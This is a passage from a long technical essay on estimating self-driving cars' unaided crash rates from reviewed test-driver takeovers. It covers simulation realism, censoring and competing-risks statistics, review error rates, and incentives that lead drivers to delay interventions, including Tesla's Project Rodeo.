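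Recent systems create new sensor data instead, and *SimScale* (2025) describes two ways to do this. The first, scene reconstruction, turns the recorded images into a three-dimensional model of the street. A common technique, Gaussian splatting, builds the model from very many soft, coloured blobs, and a computer adjusts their position, shape and colour until images of the model match the recording. Engineers can then move a virtual camera within the model to create new images. The second uses a learned world model, the neural network introduced in the previous section, to generate video from earlier frames and, in some systems, a map of the lanes and vehicles.

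*FlowSim* (2026) points out that a reconstruction is fitted to a single recorded path, so when the simulated car leaves that path, the reconstruction must extrapolate views that no camera captured. A world model can fill these gaps more convincingly because it has learned what streets usually look like, but a reviewer can't rely on it to show what was actually there. For example, if no sensor recorded the space behind a van, neither method can establish whether a child was standing there.

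*FlowSim* describes a way to skip images and directly simulate the internal numbers that a particular driving network would have computed from them. This removes a step that can introduce errors, but a human reviewer can't look at those numbers and notice that a pedestrian is missing.

### How realistic the generated data are

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests whether artificial images change the performance of a driving network trained only on real ones. When artificial views replaced real ones, the network's score for mapping its surroundings fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its path-planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. The paper concludes that the images are good enough for evaluating planning. That is reasonable for comparing average performance, but the scores are less reassuring for a single takeover, because an average can hardly change while some individual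 decisions become much worse and others better.

Jannussi and colleagues compared simulated drives with real ones. Their research car drove along a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars that narrowed the lane. A neural network steered using images from the front camera, and a separate controller held the speed at 20 km/h. The car completed all three runs. The team then rebuilt the street in the CARLA simulator and had the same network steer. With CARLA's ordinary graphics, the network failed every time after about a fifth of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting a car. With images from Gaussian splatting, it completed all three runs.

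This result shows that an ordinary simulator can mislead reviewers. If a test driver had taken over at the start of the street, a simulation with CARLA's standard graphics would have shown the takeover preventing a crash. The real car didn't crash there in any of its runs. The reconstruction correctly showed no crash, but its path was outside the reference corridor at 67.3% of the measured points, by an average of 0.49 metres at those points. An error of that size can determine whether a car scrapes a parked van. The simulated car also steered more smoothly than the real one. The reconstruction had no moving road users, which the team leaves to future work, so the study didn't test how well a simulator predicts people's reactions.

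The largest of these comparisons is in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a technical report on a world model trained on about 21,000 hours of driving. NVIDIA compared the model with its own reconstruction-based simulator in 501 scenes of 20 seconds each. Both simulators ranked four versions of driving software in the same order by collisions and departures from the road. Because the test compared two simulators, NVIDIA goes too far in calling the result direct evidence that the world model is a faithful stand-in for the real world. NVIDIA also counted incidents only while the car was within 4 metres of the recorded path, where reconstruction works best. And a simulator can rank four systems correctly while getting the number of crashes wrong for all of them.

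*NVIDIA OmniDreams* gives more detail on when the images deteriorate. Near the recorded path, the two simulators, a reconstruction and a world model, produced similarly realistic video. Further away, the reconstruction became much worse while the world model stayed more stable. But the world model's video got worse over time. Its score on a measure of statistical difference from real video (lower is better) rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds of a 20-second drive to 268.4 in the last five. A few seconds after a takeover should therefore be easier to generate than a long journey.

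In a separate NVIDIA test on 574 scenes, one driving network had a collision rate of 6.9%, with rear collisions accounting for 5.3 percentage points. If the vehicles behind kept to their recorded paths, some of these rear collisions may have occurred because those vehicles couldn't brake as real drivers would have, a flaw that realistic images don't correct.

World models may also simulate crashes poorly, since ordinary driving footage contains very few of them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes a test with 100 videos in which the correct continuation is a collision. Raters watch each generated clip without knowing which model produced it and decide whether the collision happens. If it doesn't, they note what happened instead. The other road user may swerve or vanish, the car may leave its specified path, or the scene may freeze. In a takeover review, any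 of these would produce a false verdict of no contact, so the reviewer should watch the simulated clip and not rely on the verdict alone.

### Recreating a real event or inventing a dangerous one

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for simulations with a different purpose. *CounterScene* (Jing, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe recorded scene and changes the behaviour of the road user who kept it safe, for example by making a waiting car pull out. Over long simulations, it produced a collision rate of 22.7%, compared with 12.3% for the best earlier method. The extra collisions are useful there because the aim is to create difficult tests for driving software, but in a takeover simulator they would be errors.

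*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) also generates crashes, and aims for a realistic sequence of human behaviour before each one. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* stays closer to real events. It uses 143 recorded crashes to set ranges for two vehicles' speeds, the distance between them and the leading vehicle's braking, then combines these values into 60,480 test scenarios. All of these scenarios are possible, but passing or failing them can't settle whether a particular takeover was needed.

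Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes are closer to a takeover review because each starts from a real event. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reconstructed 72 crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it prevented 82% of the crashes and made another 10% less severe. However, Scanlon and colleagues warn that single events are hard to simulate from police reports alone. A police report is a much poorer record than a test car's sensor log, and the software had to replace the human early enough to change the event.

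Real takeovers can also show which situations invented tests leave out. For *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, Waymo reviewed simulated collisions that followed takeovers to see whether its test scenarios covered them. Of the events they didn't cover, 46 (43%) involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in novel ways. Simulated collisions are useful for this even if some would not have happened in reality, because each one only has to suggest a scenario worth testing.

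### Testing the predictions

The most direct test would use stretches of road where the software drove and nobody intervened. Engineers could pick a moment, pretend a takeover happened then, simulate the next ten seconds and compare the result with the log. They could measure the error in the car's position, the smallest gap to other road users and whether the simulator predicted a contact that didn't happen.

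Such a test needs a very large sample. Waymo's 29 simulated contacts came from at least 29,000 disengagements, so a simulator that wrongly predicted contact in one of every thousand harmless events could have produced all 29. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 stretches with no false alarms. Waymo's staff also examined the events in which the simulator predicted contact, which should have removed the more obvious errors.

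Uneventful driving can't show how often the simulator misses a crash. To measure that, engineers need recordings of real collisions that happened while the software was driving, and these are rare. They could add staged conflicts on a test track, with dummies in place of people, or use a second simulator as a substitute for reality. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* uses a second simulator in its benchmark. The benchmark re-runs a situation with a different action, and also runs that action without the dangerous event. This shows whether a model has predicted the event's consequences or only produced ordinary traffic. But a second simulator can't reveal mistakes that it shares with the first.

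Neither Schwall and colleagues nor Waymo's later discussion of its evidence reports a test on stretches of driving without takeovers. The Munich street experiment is a small test of this kind, on a single route with no moving traffic.

### Comparing predictions with driverless miles

Three years after Waymo published its predictions, its researchers Favaro, Victor and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* that they expect a company to rely on supervised driving and simulation before it removes the test driver, and increasingly on observed driverless miles afterwards. To predict how a new software release will perform, Waymo combines driverless results from earlier versions, supervised driving and simulation. It then monitors the cars in service to check and improve its predictions.

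Driverless miles also have limits as evidence. Waymo's cars detect even very minor contacts, whereas people in the US don't report an estimated 59.7% of damage-only crashes and 24.3% of injury crashes to the police. Human records of serious crashes are much better, but driverless cars have had too few such crashes for reliable statistics. Favaro and colleagues call this a "credibility paradox", and it is one reason Waymo still tests severe conflicts in simulation.

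Waymo's first million driverless miles are a poor test of its 2020 predictions. The 2020 record contains 47 actual and simulated contacts over about 6.2 million miles, or 7.6 per million, while the first million driverless miles had 20. The gap is too large to be chance, but the simulations did not necessarily miss more than half of the contacts. Favaro and colleagues stress that the two datasets come from different types of operation and that only the earlier one includes simulated contacts. The software had also changed since 2019, and by 2023 Waymo was operating in California as well as Arizona. Any of these differences could have raised or lowered the number of contacts.

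The types of contact differ too. In the 2020 record, 15 of the 47 contacts involved crossing or turning paths, which are typical of intersections. If the mix had stayed the same, about six of the 20 driverless contacts would have been of this kind, yet Favaro and colleagues report that none was related to an intersection. The software may have become better at intersections, the cars may have met fewer difficult ones, or the 2020 simulations may have predicted too many collisions there. The published totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The 2020 paper's driverless miles are too few to help, because one contact in 65,000 miles is compatible with any long-run rate from 0.4 to 86 contacts per million miles.

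A fair comparison would keep the software and the roads the same. Waymo could simulate the takeovers from a supervised test, publish the expected number and types of contacts, and then run the same version without drivers. If it correctly predicted 7.6 contacts per million miles, a million driverless miles would usually produce between 3 and 13. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day at an average of 30 km/h could cover that distance in about two days. The supervised test would cost more, because Waymo would have to pay test drivers to watch the software over a similar distance while keeping it unchanged.

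## From reviewed takeovers to an estimate of the unaided crash rate

Any company that reviews its takeovers can calculate a figure like Waymo's 7.6 contacts per million miles, but its reliability depends on how many takeovers there are, how rarely they are needed and how often the reviewers are wrong.

### The formula

Let *p*ᵢ again be the probability that the system would have had a contact without takeover *i*. Then

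unaided rate = (contacts without a takeover + sum of *p*ᵢ over all takeovers) / miles in automated mode.

A contact without a takeover counts in full, because nobody intervened. A contact that followed a takeover counts only as its *p*ᵢ, since the takeover may have caused it. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe a possible example from Mountain View, California, in *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* A Waymo prototype was yielding to a pedestrian but had not stopped, and the test driver took over as a precaution. The driver could do little except brake, and a vehicle changing lanes hit the car from behind. Without the takeover, the car might have avoided that impact, or it might have run into the vehicle ahead, which was also yielding. If a reviewer puts the chance of any contact without the takeover at 40%, the event adds 0.4 to the total instead of 1.

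Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles and has six contacts, including this one. The probabilities for its other takeovers add up to 6.6. The observed rate is 6 / 2 = 3 contacts per million miles, and the unaided rate is (5 + 0.4 + 6.6) / 2 = 6.

Waymo's cars touched something 20 times in 6.165 million miles, or about three times per million miles. Schwall and colleagues counted two of those contacts among the 29 simulated ones, so adding 29 to 20 would count them twice. The formula therefore gives (18 + 29) / 6.165 = 7.6 contacts per million miles. Schwall and colleagues made no deduction for contacts caused by takeovers, but deducting one from the 18 would only lower the rate to 7.5.

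Outsiders often can't even divide crashes by miles driven. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a road-safety institute that US insurers fund, explains that companies have to report crashes to the federal database, but not the miles they drive or whether a human driver was involved in those miles.

### The 62% figure

The later claim that human presence had prevented 62% of crashes comes from Waymo's counts, with 29 simulated contacts divided by the total of 47. Strictly, takeovers prevented only 27 of the 47, or 57%, because the two reclassified contacts did happen in a milder form. "Crashes" is also a strong word for a list that includes pedestrians and cyclists bumping into a stationary car. With so few events, the 62% is consistent with a long-run share anywhere between about 47% and 74%.

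Without the test driver, contacts would rise from 20 to 47, an increase of 135%, not 62%.

The figure is also a poor guide to how ordinary owners of cars with driver assistance would perform. Waymo chose test drivers with good records, trained them in defensive driving and continually checked them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expected them to avoid collisions better than people driving normally, and warned against using their performance to predict that of other drivers.

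### Takeovers as censoring

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. An observation is censored if it stops before the event. When a patient moves abroad during a drug trial, her doctors know only that she was alive when she left. A takeover also censors a drive. If the test driver takes over after 300 miles, nobody knows how much further the system would have driven before a contact.

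Censoring at the end of a shift does not bias the estimate, because that moment is no more dangerous than any other. But a takeover made for safety ends the observation just as the danger rises. An analyst who treats the two alike counts the safe miles before the takeover but not the contact that might have followed, so the estimated rate is too low.

Waymo's data indicate how large this bias can be. Suppose there were 30,000 takeovers and each replaced a tenth of a mile of automated driving (ten seconds at 36 mph), for a total of 3,000 miles. At the observed rate of three contacts per million miles, the system would have had about 0.009 contacts over that distance, but Waymo's simulations produced 29.

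The observed rate also depends on who is supervising. If a system would have ten contacts per million miles on its own, a driver who prevents eight leaves two and a driver who prevents nine leaves one, so the same software looks twice as safe with the second driver.

A rate of contacts per supervised mile is still a valid measure of supervised driving. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that such rates can be estimated even when a competing event cuts observation short, but that they are not answers to a "what if" question.

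### What event times alone can't reveal

Contacts and takeovers are competing risks, because once one happens, we can't observe when the other would have happened. Tsiatis (1975) proved in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* that the times and types of the observed events can't determine how often one would happen if the other couldn't. A model with independent risks can always be built to fit such data perfectly, but infinitely many models with linked risks may fit equally well, so a good fit is no evidence of independence.

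Tsiatis illustrated this with two invented causes of death. With the stronger of the two links he tried between them, an animal exposed only to the first cause has a 67% chance of reaching age 4. Wrongly assuming that the causes are independent gives 30%, even if the calculation is otherwise flawless. The assumption is too pessimistic in that example, but it is too optimistic for takeovers, because people tend to take over when a crash is near.

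Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, studied the same problem in machines. An engineer who services a machine before it fails hides the failure, much as a test driver hides a crash. They remark that it would be "a poor engineer who preventively maintains independently of the component lifetime", and a test driver who took over at random would be no better. In one of their examples, the machine's own failure rate is constant, and failures make up the same share of all events at any age. The failure rate must then lie between two limits:

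observed failures per hour ≤ rate without maintenance < failures and maintenance combined per hour.

For a car, we measure exposure in miles instead of hours. With 18 contacts and 30,000 takeovers in 6.165 million miles, the unaided rate could be anywhere from about 3 to about 4,900 contacts per million miles. The upper limit assumes that every takeover prevented a contact that was about to happen. The lower limit assumes that takeovers are independent of impending contacts, which is the most favourable assumption the data allow.

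Extra assumptions can narrow the range. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes one in which a machine gives off a warning before it fails, and the maintenance crew notices it with a probability that doesn't depend on when the failure would have come. The failures that still occur are then a fair sample of all failures, including those the crew prevented. Unneeded takeovers break this assumption, because the longer a car could go without crashing, the more chances a nervous driver has to take over first. An analyst could instead assume a particular mathematical link between the two risks, but would need to know that link in advance.

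Background data, such as the weather or the type of road, may also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which background data make it possible to recover the separate risks in two standard types of model. The analyst still has to assume that the risks depend on these data in the way the model requires.

Reviewing takeovers adds information that event times don't contain. A reviewer uses the sensor log from each takeover to judge whether the car would have crashed without it, so the analyst doesn't have to assume a general link between takeovers and crashes. The estimate then depends on how often those judgements are right.

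### How rare events magnify review errors

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A fleet has 30,000 takeovers, of which 30 were needed to prevent a contact. The review misses 10% of the needed ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it reports

0.9 × 30 + 0.001 × 29,970 = 27 + 30 = 57.

The reviewers judge 99.9% of the takeovers correctly but still report almost twice the true number of needed ones. More than half of their flags are false because only one takeover in a thousand was needed, and even a tiny error rate across so many takeovers produces 30 mistakes.

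A company that knows its error rates can correct the total:

needed takeovers = (flags − *f* × takeovers) / (*s* − *f*),

where *s* is the share of needed takeovers that the review catches and *f* is the share of unneeded ones that it wrongly flags. For 57 flags this gives (57 − 30) / 0.899 = 30, the right answer. But the result is extremely sensitive to *f*:

| Unneeded takeovers wrongly flagged | Needed takeovers implied by 57 flags |
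|---|---|
| 0.05% | 47 |
| 0.10% | 30 |
| 0.15% | 13 |

To tell these cases apart, a company would have to test its review on tens of thousands of harmless events.

Rechecking the 57 flagged takeovers more carefully takes little work and should remove many of the false ones. However, it can't recover the three needed takeovers that the review missed, because they are among the 29,943 it cleared. If the company rechecks only the flags, it will correct only the mistakes that make the software look worse than it is.

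### Confidence limits for small counts

Even a perfect review would leave the uncertainty of small numbers, since another year on the same roads with the same software would produce a different count. If contacts occur independently and at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which gives these 95% limits:

| Events counted | Limits for the long-run average | Per million miles, over 6.165 million miles |
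|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.0 | 0 to 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.004 to 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 0.26 to 1.9 |
| 18 | 10.7 to 28.4 | 1.7 to 4.6 |
| 47 | 34.5 to 62.5 | 5.6 to 10.1 |

When a fleet records no events, the limit on its rate is one-sided. If a fleet averages *m* events over a given distance, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 3.0. A count of zero is therefore compatible with an average of up to three events over that distance. Waymo had no actual or simulated contacts in the two higher severity grades, S2 and S3, so its record is compatible with up to one such event every 2 million miles.

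When reviewers give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error of the numerator is roughly

√(contacts without a takeover + sum of *p*ᵢ²).

With verdicts of only 0 or 1, as in Waymo's published counts, this is √47, or about 7.

None of these limits allows for mistakes in the review itself. If the modelled human drivers react too quickly, making every *p*ᵢ a third too low, the sum will also be a third too low. Driving more miles and reviewing more takeovers would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

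### Reviewing only a sample

A company that can't afford to review 30,000 takeovers can review some of them and weight the results. Each reviewed takeover stands for all the similar ones that nobody looked at:

estimated sum = sum of (*p*ᵢ / probability that the company selected takeover *i*).

Suppose the company reviews all 300 takeovers that involved hard braking or a sharp swerve, and a random 1% (297) of the other 29,700. It finds 24 needed takeovers in the first group and one in the second. The one in the second group had a 1% chance of being selected, so it counts as 100. This makes the estimate 124 needed takeovers, compared with 25 from a simple count.

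That estimate is correct on average but very unstable. A count of one is compatible with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6, so the routine group could contain anywhere from about 3 to about 560 needed takeovers. If the reviewers had found none there, the estimate would have been 24, with up to 300 more still possible. Reviewing 10% of the routine group would cut that upper limit to 30 but would take 2,970 reviews instead of 297.

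A good test driver acts early and gently, so some needed takeovers will look routine. To reduce the review work, a company can run a quick simulation of every takeover, then review by hand all the suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest. The sample has to be random because if engineers pick the takeovers that seem interesting, the selection probabilities are unknown and the weights can't be calculated.

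### Mixing companies, software versions, roads and drivers

Pooling data gives larger counts and narrower intervals, but the average may not describe any real system. Banerjee and colleagues pooled California reports from 12 companies, covering 1.1 million miles and 5,328 disengagements. They give an average of 262 miles per disengagement, calculated by car and company, while dividing total miles by total disengagements gives 210. Neither average represents the individual companies well. In the later of the two reporting periods, Waymo drove more than 5,000 miles per disengagement and Bosch drove less than one. Over both periods, Waymo accounted for 95% of the miles but 9% of the disengagements.

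Pooling roads can even make an improvement look like a decline. In this invented example, a company moves much of its testing into the city centre as it releases a new version:

| | Contacts per million miles, suburbs | Contacts per million miles, centre | Share of miles in the centre | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2 | 20 | 10% | 3.8 |
| New version | 1.5 | 15 | 50% | 8.3 |

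The new version's contact rate is 25% lower on both kinds of road, yet its pooled rate is more than twice as high as the old version's. The company can avoid this misleading comparison by calculating a rate for each kind of road and applying the same mix of roads to both versions. If 30% of miles are in the centre, the old version has 7.4 contacts per million miles and the new one has 5.6.

Waymo's figure of 7.6 comes from one area, so mixed roads are less of a problem. But it combines all the software versions that Waymo tested there in 2019 and may not be accurate for any one of them.

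In principle, the estimate shouldn't depend on how careful the test driver is, because the formula includes contacts the driver prevents through *p*ᵢ and counts those the driver allows as actual contacts. In practice, review errors make it depend on how often the driver takes over. If more cautious drivers had taken over 60,000 times in the earlier example, with the same 30 needed takeovers, the review would have reported 87 needed takeovers instead of 57. Drivers who switch to manual before every difficult junction create a different problem, because those junctions are then missing from the record unless somebody simulates them too.

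The usual remedy is to analyse each group separately, but the counts become small. Splitting 47 contacts evenly among six combinations of version and road would leave about eight in each, and the 95% confidence limits for a count of eight are 3.5 and 15.8.

### Comparing versions and predicting serious crashes

The estimate is most useful for comparing software versions, because some review errors affect both. If a new version halves the needed takeovers in the earlier example from 30 to 15, the reported number falls from 57 to about 43. The improvement is still visible, but as a drop of 24% instead of 50%. The company also needs enough miles for the comparison. At 7.6 contacts per million miles, the old version would have about 23 contacts in 3 million miles and a version with half the rate would have about 11, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance. Schwall and colleagues similarly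 conclude that 6.1 million miles are enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two lowest severity grades.

Finding faults in the software takes much less data than estimating its crash rate. Waymo's engineers would have reason to examine how the software handles right turns even if only one of the four simulated contacts during those turns would have happened on a real road.

Multiplying the number of contacts by a fixed fraction is not a reliable way to predict deaths, because some types of collision are deadlier than others. Schwall and colleagues give US figures for urban roads with speed limits up to 45 mph. Rear-end collisions make up 34% of crashes but 5% of fatal ones, while cars hitting pedestrians or cyclists make up 2% of crashes and 33% of fatal ones. If a system started from this mix, halved the rear-end collisions and doubled the collisions with pedestrians and cyclists,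 it would have 15% fewer crashes in total but about 30% more fatal ones, assuming each type stayed as deadly as before.

A test fleet doesn't drive nearly enough to measure its rate of serious crashes by counting them. To show with 95% confidence that a system has less than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is roughly the human rate in the US, a company would need 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo's test drivers would have taken 49 years to supervise that distance at their 2019 pace. Its driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026. Waymo (2026) reports that these cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. This is the company's own analysis, but it doesn't depend on reviewed takeovers.

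## Why drivers and companies may delay interventions

Test drivers usually know when their employer counts or grades takeovers, and that may make them wait a little longer before braking. An estimate of the unaided crash rate treats drivers' habits as fixed, so it doesn't account for any such delay.

### What half a second costs

A car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when a pedestrian steps into the road 15 metres ahead. If the driver immediately brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, the car needs

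13.9² / (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres

and comes to rest about a metre short of him. If the driver brakes half a second later, the car has already used up 6.9 of the 15 metres. It reaches the pedestrian at

√(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8.1) = 8.9 m/s,

or about 32 km/h.

| Delay before braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| None | Stops about 1 m short |
| 0.1 s | 6 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 17 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 32 km/h |
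| 1.0 s | 48 km/h |

A delay of less than a tenth of a second uses up the spare metre. Any further delay raises the impact speed quickly, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and the delay takes those metres away.

If the driver had seen the pedestrian and braked half a second earlier, with 22 metres left, a deceleration of 4.4 m/s² would have been enough. In a log, that takeover looks cautious, and a reviewer might well conclude that the software would have braked in time. A driver who expects criticism for such takeovers has a reason to delay them.

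### When waiting pays

A simple model shows how strong that reason is. Let *p* be the chance of a crash if the driver doesn't take over, and *L* the driver's loss from a crash. If a takeover always prevents the crash, the driver's average loss from waiting is *pL*. If taking over also has no downside for the driver, the driver should take over whenever *p* is above zero.

Now suppose that every takeover costs the driver *c*, perhaps through a lost bonus or an awkward talk with a supervisor. Taking over is worthwhile only if *pL* > *c*, so the driver waits until

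*p* > *c* / *L*.

A company might think it fairer to penalise only the takeovers that reviewers judge unneeded. A takeover then costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, and the driver waits until

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

If *L* is 1,000 units, the two rules give these thresholds:

| Penalty *c* | Every takeover costs *c* | Only unneeded takeovers cost *c* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 100 | 10% | 9.1% |
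| 1,000 | 100% (the driver never takes over) | 50% |

When the penalty is small, the fairer rule makes almost no difference, because most takeovers at low risk turn out to be unneeded. Under the contact standard, the rule would have penalized more than 99.9% of the disengagements in Waymo's 2020 study. It would also have penalized the safety drivers in the Munich study for all six of their over-cautious takeovers, although they had good reason to distrust the van.

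A driver with a higher threshold takes over later. Suppose the risk doubles every quarter of a second as the car approaches a hazard. If the penalty for every takeover rises from 10 to 100, a driver who would have taken over at 1% risk waits until it reaches 10%, about 0.8 seconds later. In the braking example, that delay means the car hits the pedestrian at more than 40 km/h instead of stopping in time.

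If only needed takeovers count against the company, with a penalty of *k* each, the risk threshold for taking over falls to zero as long as *k* is smaller than *L*, the loss from a crash. Unneeded takeovers carry no penalty, so the expected penalty for taking over is *pk*, while the expected loss from waiting is *pL*. Taking over is therefore better at any risk above zero.

The unaided crash rate has this property if reviewers judge correctly. A takeover adds *p* to the estimated number of contacts. Letting the software carry on also adds *p* on average, because *p* is the chance of an actual contact. The estimate therefore gives nobody a reason to wait, and the harm from a real crash is a reason to act. But if a company publishes only needed takeovers and leaves crashes out of the figure, *k* can exceed *L*. A company that is raising money might then prefer a scraped bumper to another needed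 takeover.

Mistaken verdicts bring some of the delay back. As before, let *s* be the share of needed takeovers that the review catches and *f* the share of unneeded ones that it wrongly flags as needed. When only needed takeovers count, the threshold becomes

*p* > *fk* / (*L* − (*s* − *f*)*k*).

With *k* at 500 and *s* at 90%, the threshold is 0.09% if the review wrongly flags 0.1% of the unneeded takeovers (*f*). It rises to 4.3% if *f* is 5% and to 15% if *f* is 20%. Needed takeovers that the review misses don't raise the threshold, because the company isn't penalized for them. Review errors matter less when the penalty falls on unneeded takeovers. With *c* at 100, that threshold stays between 7.5% and 9.2% over the same range of *f*.

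The risk at which a driver should take over also depends on whose costs the model includes. Suppose a crash costs everyone combined 1,000 but costs the company only 200, and the company loses 100 from every takeover. The company would want its drivers to wait until the risk of a crash reached 50%, whereas counting everyone's costs would put the threshold at 10%. The driver may disagree with the company, since he is in the car and the police may blame him for the crash. A company can largely remove this conflict by taking responsibility for needed takeovers itself and never holding any takeover against a driver. Review can therefore make drivers more or less cautious, depending on which verdicts are penalized and who bears the penalty.

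Real drivers don't calculate *p*, and taking over isn't always safe. If sudden braking brings a 0.1% chance of being hit from behind, and that collision would be as bad as the one ahead, a driver should wait until the chance of a collision ahead is above 0.1%. This risk justifies a small threshold for intervening, but it doesn't justify raising the threshold because the company wants better statistics.

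### The argument over disengagement counts

Koopman argues that publishing California's disengagement figures makes companies compete on them. Journalists rank the companies, and those near the top advertise their position. Because developers reveal little else about their progress, a company's next round of funding may depend on the number. A company that tells its test drivers to take over quickly looks worse than one that lets them wait longer. Koopman expects staff to let borderline cases go and persuade themselves that the car was probably safe enough, though he doesn't claim that companies deliberately put people at risk.

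In his main example, a test car is about to run a red light late at night. The driver has instructions to keep the numbers good, sees no cross traffic and lets the car go through. Nobody gets hurt and the company has no disengagement to report. The model predicts this choice, since even a tiny penalty outweighs a collision risk close to zero. Reviewers applying the contact standard would agree with the driver. But they probably wouldn't see the case, because the log would contain no intervention, and the engineers may never learn that the software missed a red light.

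Koopman adds that a company's count can rise even when it is making good progress, for instance because it has started testing in rain or trained its drivers to be more careful. Something similar may have happened to Waymo. According to *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell sharply after it moved to a new vehicle and shifted testing from Silicon Valley to San Francisco, where the streets are much more complex.

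Companies can also improve their count by choosing easy roads. Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* quotes law professor Bryant Walker Smith as calling comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless". He said that he would look good if he registered in California and never tested there, and better still if he drove many easy freeway miles in the state and did his real testing elsewhere. Jalopnik reports a related complaint about demonstration rides from Kyle Vogt of Cruise, who wrote that companies pick routes with few cyclists or pedestrians and limit the manoeuvres the car attempts. In GM Authority's *GM Cruise Co-Founder And CTO Kyle Vogt Says It's Time For New* (2020), he adds that on complex enough streets even a well-trained, attentive person can hardly avoid touching the wheel. Vogt had an interest in this argument, since Cruise tested in San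 Francisco. Easy routes make the figures misleading, but unlike late takeovers, they don't make the driving more dangerous.

In *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019), Templeton argued that California measures the wrong thing, because the public has an interest in whether testing is safe, not in how good the prototypes are. He also argued that the reports push companies towards practices that may be unsafe. In *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (2021), he wrote that Waymo disregards disengagements when a simulation shows that nothing bad would have happened. He called this probably the right approach, since test drivers shouldn't be afraid to take over because of a government report. (Templeton owned some Google stock at the time.) His reasoning matches the model, in which a company that answers only for needed takeovers has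 no reason to discourage the others. Waymo's approach works only if the simulations are accurate and the standard for a bad outcome covers more than contact.

He also suggested leaving the metric aside and making the company pay at least two or three times as much for each robot crash as a negligent human driver would have to pay. In the model, this raises *L*. With a penalty of 100 on every takeover, tripling *L* from 1,000 to 3,000 lowers the threshold from 10% to 3.3%. The change gives companies a stronger reason to prevent crashes however they count takeovers, but it does little about the empty red light, where a crash was unlikely.

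The four critics argue mostly from incentives, and none names a driver who waited in order to protect a published figure. But pressure on drivers could still have a large effect on the count, because drivers' decisions make up most of it. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that drivers initiated 86% of disengagements on average in the California reports for 2022 and 2023, in some cases out of an abundance of caution. Drivers initiated only 20% in Google's first report, but the companies and definitions differ, so the two figures don't show a trend.

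The counts can be defended because the public had little else to go on. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* notes that, without federal rules, the reports were one of the few ways to compare the leading companies. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*, an article on the website of the consumer group Consumer Watchdog, lists many reservations but still finds useful information in the descriptions of software glitches and human takeovers. Even Vogt thought the data gave people a good sense of what was happening on the roads, though he objected to using it to rank companies or judge whether a product was ready. That distinction seems right. Outsiders know about the 13 simulated contacts in Google's early testing because the company had to file a report, and they learned more from that number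 than from any ranking by miles per disengagement.

### Project Rodeo

The most detailed account of deliberate delay comes from Business Insider's October 2024 investigation of Project Rodeo, a group of Tesla test drivers. *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever* (Braga, 2024) reports that the investigation drew on interviews with nine current and former drivers and three engineers from California, Florida and Texas, most of whom asked to remain anonymous.

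Project Rodeo had several teams. The "golden manual" team drove by the rules without any driver assistance, while the "critical intervention" team let the software continue after it made a mistake. Electrek's *Tesla self-driving test driver* relays that three members of the critical intervention team, and five other drivers who knew its work, said that its drivers trained to take over only to prevent a crash. Drivers and internal documents described cars that rolled through red lights, swerved into other lanes or ignored speed limits while the software stayed in control. Some of these drivers reported doing much the same as Koopman's hypothetical driver at the empty junction.

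One former tester said that his car came within about three feet of a cyclist, who jumped off his bike in terror before the tester braked. His trainer was pleased and called the late reaction "perfect". At 50 km/h, a car covers three feet in less than a tenth of a second. John Bernal, a former test driver and data analyst, said that nobody had told him to break the law on purpose but that his superiors had strongly implied that he should. He had learned to wait until the wheels touched the white line before braking. Drivers in other roles also felt that they had to let risky situations continue to keep their jobs, a pressure that the model represents as a large *c*.

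The engineers said they wanted more data. A former Autopilot engineer said that if drivers intervened too early, the team never reached the moment that explained the software's decision. The engineers' explanation did not involve public statistics, which are an unlikely motive anyway because Tesla classed its product as driver assistance and, as Templeton noted in 2021, reported no autonomous test miles to California.

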